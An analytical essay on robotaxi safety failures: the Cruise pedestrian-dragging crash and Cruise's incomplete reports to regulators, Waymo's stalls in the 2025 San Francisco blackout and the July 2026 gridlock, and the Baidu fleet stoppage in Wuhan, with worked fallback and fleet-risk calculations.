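After an impact, Cruise's collision detection system estimated the severity and chose a response. For this purpose it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so its failure to recognise the pedestrian made no difference, but its error about her position did.

To work out which side of the taxi had been hit, the system looked up where objects had been just before contact. The lidars supplying this information detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed out towards the next lane, so the system registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the system instead selected a less severe response, pulling over in the outermost lane.

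The taxi was already in that lane, so it should have stayed where it had stopped. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot, and the taxi set off again 0.05 seconds after stopping. It would probably have stayed still if either the map or the diagnosis had been correct.

The pedestrian's lower legs remained visible to a camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. The taxi stopped because her body resisted its motion, so that the left rear wheel rotated differently from the others until the software registered a degraded state, meaning that the taxi had lost some of its ability to drive.

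Exponent writes that this triggered an immediate stop, while Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of the state calls for a gradual one. The figures support Koopman, because the taxi took three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph. Its average deceleration was therefore no more than 1.1 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the average in its first stop. Without the wheel check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

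A monitor designed to detect vehicle malfunctions therefore limited the injury, although it had no data showing that a person was there. It worked because the wheel sensors did not depend on the object tracking that had produced the wrong diagnosis.

### A fallback suited to another accident

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the taxis often pulled over after a collision to reduce both danger and disruption. This makes sense if another car has scraped the taxi's door, because staying in a traffic lane risks a second crash. A stop at the roadside is then a better minimal risk condition. But the same manoeuvre causes the injury it is meant to prevent when a person is under the taxi. In runtime assurance terms, the system misidentified its state and so started the backup from a state in which the backup was unsafe.

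Choosing a fallback from the most likely diagnosis ignores the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the vehicle, $H$ the harm of moving in that case, and $C$ the cost of staying put. If moving is otherwise harmless, it is the better choice only when

$$pH < C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{C}{H}.$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times worse than blocking a lane for a few minutes, the taxi should move only when the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Even if a side collision is by far the most likely explanation, the chance that someone is underneath could still be much higher than that. The software had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away and then lost her, which was a further reason for doubt. Koopman proposes that no vehicle should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including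 anyone who might be underneath.

### Checks that could have kept the taxi still

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) both argue that the taxi should have waited for them. It would have had to wait only about three seconds after its first stop for staff to connect, but they would also have needed to make the right decision. One of them saw the pedestrian on the bonnet, according to interview notes, yet remote assistance described the accident as a "minor collision". Waiting would therefore have protected people reliably only if staff had been required to locate everyone involved before releasing the taxi.

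An onboard check would not need a network connection. The left front wheel ran over the pedestrian 0.23 seconds after impact, which triggered the anti-lock brakes. A side collision does not normally put an object under a front wheel, so the software could have treated the two signals as contradictory and kept the taxi stationary. A bump in the road might cause a false alarm, but only if it coincided with a collision. Cruise later updated its collision detection system and reported that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary.

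The published analyses by Exponent and Koopman do not estimate how many needless stops such checks would cause. A rough calculation suggests that the disruption would be modest, because the checks apply only after a collision. Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If its taxis hit something other than a vehicle once every 100,000 miles, and each wait for remote staff blocked a lane for two minutes, there would be 100 to 1,000 waits for every collision with a risk of serious injury. Those waits would block lanes for a total of about 3 to 33 hours.

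That seems a good trade-off on average, but in the worst cases stopping can itself be harmful. A stationary taxi might block an ambulance, and stopping was a harmful fallback for Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have led Cruise's designers to favour moving out of the way quickly.

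A safety driver in the taxi could also have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down before the first impact. Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early.

### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian. Some of them would brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the taxi's second movement the "biggest issue". The staff nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then wait for questions.

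At the NHTSA meeting, connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. DMV officials say the video they saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recall playing the full version, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but considered the dispute irrelevant because the company should have described the dragging aloud.

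NHTSA also requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's one-day report omitted the dragging, although the company had sent the agency the full video about an hour earlier. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report, under a procedure that required approval from a senior lawyer and the communications director. The ten-day report repeated the omission, and Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. On the day after the crash, its press staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior members of the team knew otherwise.

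These omissions could have made a regulator more confident in the system, when the crash should have made them less confident. Without the last seven seconds, the crash seems to reflect well on Cruise, since a human driver caused it and the taxi braked hard. But the taxi's behaviour in those seconds contradicts any claim that its fallback reliably leads to a safe state.

Collecting more reports does not correct this bias, because a company has the most reason to omit the events that count most against it. Incident reports, which the United Nations rules of 2026 also require, therefore need to be checked against independent records. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise later reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four other reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

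Cruise's own managers also lacked some of the information. On the night of the crash, a contractor photographed a trail of blood that began two or three car lengths behind the taxi. The company did not interview the remote assistance staff until more than a week later. Even a completely candid manager could therefore have given regulators a false account in the first few hours.

Even a complete account would have left the size of the risk uncertain. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise driving. If dangerous collisions happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as the company later estimated, the chance of at least one in five million miles is between 5 and 39 per cent, so the earlier record could easily have looked clean despite the defect. When engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called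 the crash an "edge case", and Cruise kept its taxis on the road.

Investigators also reached different conclusions about intent. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. It had interviewed only Cruise's employees and contractors, not the regulators. Cruise later admitted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission is stronger evidence of intent, although it was part of a negotiated agreement with prosecutors.

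### Suspension, penalties and the end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the taxi's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the second movement, which had hindered the DMV's assessment of safety. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA had meanwhile opened a wider investigation into how Cruise's vehicles behaved around pedestrians, after receiving two crash reports and finding two public reports of vehicles encroaching on people in crosswalks.

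Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its employees, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In a letter to regulators accompanying the two investigations, Cruise said it deeply regretted its "mistakes and failings". Koopman argues that the poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced the company to shut down its operations.

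The fines came to about $2.1 million. California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024 and required two years of regular reports on the company's operations, software updates and traffic violations. The agreement with prosecutors, announced that November, added a $500,000 criminal fine and allowed prosecutors to revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms within three years.

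Cruise resumed testing in Arizona but never restored its driverless taxi service. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine Cruise's technical team with its own to develop driver assistance for privately owned cars.

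## Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. The cars could cross a junction with dead lights by themselves, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe, and by early evening the staff could not keep up. Cars waited in junctions and traffic lanes, and some stopped cars held up fire crews and an ambulance. Waiting for a person can be a sensible fallback, and might have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise collision, but it worked badly here because so many cars did it at once.

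### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo gave its account in a filing of 30 January 2026 to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees paid robotaxi rides in the state (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. In some cases the car also sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for a reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo post from the week of the outage, explains that the company introduced this check early in its deployment and that it had worked in smaller power cuts.

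The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. The table combines the two filings.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| About 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
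| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
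| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's post. The filing also records 1,593 stoppages, which the CPUC defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car, including some cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

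One car could stop several times, and the average was about two stops per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confuses stops with vehicles when it writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count also includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers' erratic behaviour, so not every stop happened at a dark signal. Even if every stop had, fewer than one in four crossings would have involved a long wait. A car waiting in a traffic lane delays everyone behind it as well as its own passengers, which makes even that rate harder to tolerate.

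Waymo at first refused to give these figures, citing trade secrets at a CPUC conference on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026) pointed out in its reply to Waymo's later filing that it still leaves out how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took and how many cars waited at junctions. The alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, added that stops much shorter than two minutes can also cause long tailbacks. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how overloaded the staff were.

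### The city's evidence

SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency considers these numbers far too low because its staff were too busy to record everything. It also acknowledges that it often can't separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut.

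During the power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

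The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The two filings differ on how often police and firefighters had to move cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases and the city had documented at least four, so the company seems to have had incomplete information about its own fleet. Waymo also wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours of the outage. The car that firefighters moved near the substation at about 2:20 p.m. may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal, but it took up their time more than two hours before the surge in requests.

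### How remote assistance becomes overloaded

Suppose that $s$ people answer requests and each answer takes $m$ minutes. Together they can deal with $s/m$ requests a minute. If $r$ requests arrive each minute, then

$$\text{growth of the backlog per minute} = r - \frac{s}{m} \quad \text{whenever } r > \frac{s}{m}.$$

Waymo has not published the real values, so the following numbers are invented. Ten people who each need half a minute per request can handle 20 requests a minute.

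| Requests per minute | Growth of the backlog per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for a car that asks then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | Few | Short |
| 24 | 4 | 120 | 6 minutes |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 15 minutes |

The service appears to keep up with 18 requests a minute, but at 24 the backlog grows steadily, even if the staff answer every question correctly. To stop that growth, the company has to add staff, answer faster or reduce the number of requests.

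A real backlog would eventually grow more slowly, because a waiting car reaches no more signals and so sends no new requests. But waiting cars also clog the streets, and a crowded junction probably takes longer to judge. If each answer took 45 seconds instead of 30, the same ten people could handle only about 13 requests a minute, so even 18 a minute would be too many.

On an ordinary day, the cars' requests to staff are mostly unrelated, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. The power cut was a common-cause failure that led many cars to send the same request in the same hour. Hiring staff in proportion to the fleet would not solve this. If Waymo doubled both its cars and its staff, and the cars behaved as before, the backlog of waiting cars would grow twice as fast on the same streets.

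The order in which staff answer the cars also affects how long they wait. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five stand in a line, the other four cannot move until the first gets an answer, but a system that treats each car separately might answer the fifth first. Smith suspected that managing the queue poorly could make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would explain.

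Before Waymo gave its account, Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. The company's later description points to overload. But an earthquake could still bring down the mobile network, and cars that needed help could then not reach remote staff, however many were available.

### A failure of management or of design

Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, told reporters that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. In Fortune he described an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing assistance at once. In his view, it should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

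The timeline mostly supports him. Waymo had detected dark signals since noon, and its own facilities had lost power by about 3 p.m. At 4 p.m. it told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city. It then took almost an hour to suspend the service after requests began arriving faster than staff could handle them. Suspending it earlier would have left people with fewer ways to travel when the power cut had already closed at least one train station. But fewer trips would have been lost than it seems, because cars stuck at junctions couldn't take passengers to their destinations.

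Suspending the service also takes time to work, because cars still have to finish their trips and cross dark signals on the way to a depot. This delay may be why the city's reports peaked after 6 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., Waymo's chief executive told the mayor that all the locations in the texts were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back.

Koopman's distinction between management and software is slightly too simple, because the software's design created the demand that the managers could not meet. Each car waited in place for an answer, however long that took. This is harmless when one car does it for ten seconds. The engineers had planned for a single dark signal, which was within the cars' operational design domain. But when hundreds of cars met dark signals at the same time, the whole service, including its staff, was operating outside its design envelope.

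Smith questions whether waiting in a live traffic lane should count as a minimal risk condition. The standard SAE J3016 classes a system as level 4 if it can reach such a condition without human help, and as level 3 if it may need a person to take over. Smith says a car that pauses in a lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, and wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. That minimum would push developers towards cars that cross the junction and pull over on the far side, but this would not help a car that cannot tell whether crossing is safe.

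Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking. It argued that its cars had handled most dark signals correctly and that it had already found ways to improve. Its staff were more contrite at the city hearing in March. Sam Cooper, who works on Waymo's incident response, said the company "did not perform well" in communicating with responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

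The city wanted the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with local agencies in tabletop and road exercises. Waymo's argument is reasonable if the next emergency is another power cut. The city was more concerned about earthquakes and evacuations, where fixing how the cars handle dark traffic signals would solve only a small part of the problem.

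### An alert and a map of the blackout

Waymo made two changes to how it handles power cuts. The first is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The alert is a runtime monitor for the whole fleet. A regional power cut is apparent only from the total across many cars, because a single car detects just one dark signal, which is not unusual.

An early alert could help the company clear the backlog much sooner. In the example with 24 requests a minute, suppose the company can cut them to 15 by parking cars, so that the backlog shrinks by 5 a minute. If it acts after 10 minutes, 40 cars are waiting and the backlog clears in 8 minutes, whereas after 30 minutes, 120 cars are waiting and the backlog takes 24 minutes to clear. The alert saves this time only if managers are ready to interrupt a paying service when it goes off.

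The second change lets staff mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the cars. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that the cars then don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a human check on a signal that looks dark is more useful on an ordinary day than in a widespread power cut. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software mistakes 1 working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About half of the signals that look dark are then working, so the check is worth the wait. If a power cut leaves nine signals in ten dark across a region, only about 1 in 90,000 of the signals that look dark is working, and the check reveals almost nothing new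 about the light.

But the remote staff also confirm that it is safe and appropriate to enter the junction, and knowing about the blackout isn't enough to establish that. On 20 December police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. The taxi workers' alliance cites social media reports of Waymo cars driving through dark junctions that evening without stopping. This is weak evidence, but such an error becomes more dangerous if engineers make the cars more decisive. Somebody also has to draw the boundary of the blackout correctly and remove it when the lights come back on.

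According to SFCTA, Waymo told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way of ranking reported problems by urgency. Both measures would help, but neither increases the number of people answering calls.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

The next large disruption came on 4 July 2026 and did not involve dark traffic signals. More than 100,000 people had come to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks, and the roads jammed as they left. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of battery power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nobody was injured.

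The city had planned for the event and set up a geofence, a digital boundary meant to manage traffic. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that shuttle buses were trapped in the same congestion and that tow trucks could not reach the disabled cars, so some took three to four hours to remove. Waymo pointed to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

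SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of robotaxis that sat behind a disabled Waymo at one junction instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back slowly realised that the cars would not move and overtook them one by one. This resembles the pattern Smith noticed in December, in which one stopped robotaxi held up several others.

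Neither change Waymo described in January would have helped much here, because there was no blackout to mark on a map and an alert that counts requests about dark signals would not have gone off. The gridlock is therefore not evidence that the changes would fail in another power cut, but it weakens Waymo's case that they were enough, because the fleet again blocked streets when many cars met the same unusual conditions.

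A broader monitor would track signs of trouble that do not depend on the cause, such as the number of cars that have not moved for five minutes, or the number whose remaining charge may not get them to a charger at the current speed of traffic. The charge measure would have to trigger early, because once the roads are full, cars can't get to a charger and tow trucks can't get to the cars, so the main fallback and the recovery service fail together. The only reliable remedy is to keep cars out of the area beforehand, while the roads still look normal and passengers still want rides.

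### Rules on emergencies

California had adopted stricter rules on 28 April, before the fireworks. The rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles and meet standards for remote staff.

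The 30-second limit addresses the clearest failure of December, when a dispatcher spent most of 53 minutes on hold. To meet it during a disaster, a company has to staff its hotline for the worst hour of the year. The two-minute limit is harder to rely on, because a car stuck in traffic cannot leave an area however quickly it receives the order. The July gridlock is not a clean test of the new rules, because some took effect immediately and others were due to follow over several months.

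On 8 July, four days after the fireworks, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about emergency scenes. The letter, which names no company, describes vehicles that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that a vehicle may lack a necessary ability even when nothing in it is broken. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It also promised to meet developers by the end of July and to use its enforcement powers where necessary.

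The letter deals mainly with what a vehicle detects and how it reacts. Improving these is the right remedy for a car that drives past flares into a fire scene. It would have helped the ambulance less in December, because a car can recognise an ambulance and still block it while waiting for staff to answer.

### Proof before deployment

At the end of July, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary to require four demonstrations from robotaxi companies. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) lists them and quotes the mayor's summary, "Prove it before you deploy it". Companies would have to show that they can:

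- clear disabled vehicles quickly from traffic lanes;
- change routes during an emergency as it develops;
- share live operational data with local agencies;
- withstand large surges in traffic and demand, as shown by testing.

Lurie had supported Waymo's expansion, which makes the demands harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology. They also address what went wrong. Tow trucks could not get through in July, and in December the city had to find blocked streets from phone calls and texts. Live data would have let dispatchers send an ambulance down another street, but the car would still have blocked the first one.

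Waymo could test its remote assistance without putting a car on the road, by replaying the requests of 20 December at two or three times the original rate and measuring how long the answers take. Clearing cars is harder to test. Towing a car off an empty test track would not show how long the same job takes on a jammed park road, so the test would need real congestion or a large public event. Soon after the outage, Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

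A drill can find weaknesses that would matter in any disaster, such as an understaffed hotline or a recovery plan that depends on clear roads, even though it cannot reproduce an earthquake's combination of blocked roads, broken gas pipes and lost communications. The hotline failure of June 2025 was a small warning of such a weakness, six months before the power cut.

About two weeks after Lurie's letter, the state regulator, the CPUC, allowed Waymo to expand, approving paid driverless rides across 18 counties, including new markets in Sacramento and San Diego (Electrek, 2026). The approval concerned Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which had drawn eight responses and no formal protests after a shortened protest period (CPUC, 2026). In May, Waymo had added material on what riders should do in disruptions like the December outage. These procedures are useful for riders, but they do not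 show that Waymo can keep its cars out of the way of fire engines.

California demanded proof from Waymo in November 2026, over a different problem from the power cut. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

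The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that it has corrected the problem. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Lurie wanted, but only after similar incidents in May and November. The ban also covers only one kind of road, where the danger was already known. A fleet's response to an earthquake is harder to regulate this way, because the regulator would be waiting for a disaster before asking for proof.

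## The Baidu robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan and the security of shared servers

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, some of them in the middle lanes of elevated expressways. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries. The cause was less obvious than in San Francisco, where the trouble had begun with a power cut. By early September, neither Baidu nor the authorities had published the cause in Wuhan.

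### What police and passengers reported

Calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The figure of at least 100 stopped cars comes from a traffic officer, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, and other counts range from 80 to 200. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet in the hundreds, and Caixin Global puts it at more than 1,000, so outsiders can't tell what share of it stopped. Knowing the share would help locate the fault, which was probably in something all the cars used if every car stopped, but may have been in one server or one version of the software if only a tenth did.

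*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped taxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and Carscoops (2026) also reports several collisions. Both reports are consistent with the account of the police, who ruled out injuries but not crashes.

One passenger, Lu, was stuck on the elevated Third Ring Road with lorries speeding past on both sides. His calls from the car's screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, according to 香港01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Another passenger, Zhou, said her car had warned of a problem from the start of the trip and drove for more than ten minutes before stopping on an overpass. A third pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault.

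### Competing explanations

The most specific explanation is that Baidu engineers, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop on the spot and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, summarising Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes this as a preliminary finding. Carscoops attributes the claim to an unnamed source. Investigators were expected to finish their report by the end of May.

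Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet, Jiemian News, that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without giving a source, that the connection failed and each car responded with its minimal risk manoeuvre, which was to stop where it was. An industry insider suggested that an unexpected event had set off a safety self-check. This is compatible with either of the other explanations, since the event is unspecified.

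The passengers' accounts don't settle why the cars stopped. Zhou's car reported a problem for ten minutes before it stopped, which fits a failing system better than a sudden command to stop. The third passenger's SOS call went through quickly, so the mobile network was probably working in at least that part of the city. If the cars did lose contact, the fault was more likely in Baidu's servers than in the mobile network.

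Preventing another stoppage requires stricter control over who can command the cars if the cause was an unauthorised order, or a better on-board response if it was a lost connection. A city transport official said on 2 April that the findings would be made public. Five months later, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

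### How one fault can stop a whole fleet

Robotaxis in a fleet usually run the same software, so a defect in an update reaches every car that installs it. They also contact the same servers and often use the same mobile network. A fault in any of these is a common-cause failure and can stop cars that have no individual faults.

Suppose a company runs 500 cars, and each stops because of a fault of its own once in 1,000 hours of driving. In any ten minutes, the expected number of such stops is about 0.08, so 100 at once could not be a coincidence. Now suppose that a server fault also stops the whole fleet once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. Each car's rate of stopping per hour becomes

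$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1.1}{1{,}000}.$$

An engineer who studied the cars one at a time would find only 10 per cent more stops than before, and would miss that 500 cars had blocked the city's roads at the same moment.

The company could divide the fleet into five groups of 100 cars, each with its own servers, and send every software update to one group first. If each set of servers failed as often as the original one, the same number of cars would stop over the years, but only 100 at a time, which is much easier for a city to handle. The division works only if the groups are separate. If all five use the same login system, or one engineer can send an order to all of them, the whole fleet can still stop at once.

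### Driving without the servers

A car can detect a lorry and apply its brakes without a server. The table shows one way to separate the functions that must work on board from those that can wait for a connection.

| Function | What it depends on | What the car can do if the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting obstacles, steering and braking | Onboard sensors and computers | Continue as normal |
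| Finding a shoulder or exit | Onboard computers and a stored map | Drive there and park |
| Advice from remote staff | Connection and available staff | Avoid manoeuvres that need advice |
| New bookings and payment | Servers | Accept no more passengers |
| Software and map updates | Servers | Keep the last approved version |
| A passenger's emergency call | Any working phone connection | Call through a line that bypasses the company's servers |

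Lu's car evidently could reach the shoulder, because it eventually did. According to Wang, the car moved only after the SOS system responded, so it may have been waiting for contact or permission.

Stopping in an expressway lane is dangerous because following drivers don't expect it. Suppose a van hides a stopped taxi from a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, and the van swerves away when the lorry is 40 metres from the taxi. If the lorry driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the lorry covers 33 of those metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it hits the taxi at about 74 km/h.

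A lost connection does not affect the car's sensors or brakes, so at expressway speed the car should normally keep driving. It could ignore an interruption of a few seconds, start looking for a way off the road after perhaps half a minute, and park at the first suitable place. At 60 km/h, it would reach an exit two kilometres away in two minutes. Zhu similarly said that the cars should have been able to pull over instead of stopping in traffic. But a car whose own sensors have failed may not reach the exit safely, so stopping in its lane with hazard lights on may be the least bad option.

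Even this fallback needs planning for the whole fleet, since 100 cars leaving by the same exit would block it. The servers can't assign parking places once the connection is lost, so the company could store a different list of places in each car beforehand.

### Who can command the cars

None of the reported explanations for Wuhan involves an attack, but if engineers did stop the fleet with an order, anyone who gained the same access to the servers could do it too. An intruder in the company's servers might reach every vehicle from another country, whereas a person who deceives a lidar with a laser has to be near the road and can reach only passing cars.

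Ordinary carmakers have left such routes poorly protected. In early 2026, the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry broke into the servers that two carmakers use to communicate with their customers' cars. They could unlock doors and start engines in several countries, and see the cars' locations and the owners' personal data. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* attributes the break-in to basic mistakes, such as leaving administrator passwords in publicly accessible code. The carmakers quickly fixed the flaws. The reported access did not include steering or braking, which a carmaker's phone app does not need to control. But a robotaxi company's servers may send routes, answers from remote staff and orders to stop, so a similar flaw could affect how the cars drive.

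Similar flaws have been found across the car industry. Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 vulnerabilities that the industry reported from 2022 to 2024. Chip.pl reports that the share found in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems was nearly three times that of a decade earlier, when most flaws were in the vehicles' control systems. The newer flaws are also increasingly rated serious or critical. The share may have grown partly because researchers now look harder at web services, and it does not measure how often attackers exploit the flaws. But Shah and Curry's work shows that some are easy to exploit.

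Chip.pl recommends isolating a car's driving controls from its entertainment system. In 2015, researchers took over the steering, throttle and brakes of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system, and strict isolation prevents that kind of attack. Isolation is less effective for a robotaxi because some messages from the servers are supposed to influence its driving.

Digital signatures stop a stranger from imitating the server by letting a car check who sent an order, but they don't show that the order is safe. An order from a careless engineer has a valid signature, and so does one from an intruder who controls the server. The car therefore has to check what the order would make it do. This is runtime assurance with the server as the complex controller. An onboard monitor accepts an order to stop but chooses a safe place to stop.

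The company could also require a second person to approve any order to more than a few cars. Waiting for approval would slow the company's response in an emergency and make California's two-minute limit harder to meet. As a compromise, the company could let a single operator tell any number of cars to park, but let nobody tell them to stop where they are. An intruder could still put the whole fleet out of service, but the cars would be parked at the roadside instead of standing in expressway lanes.

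### China's pause on new permits

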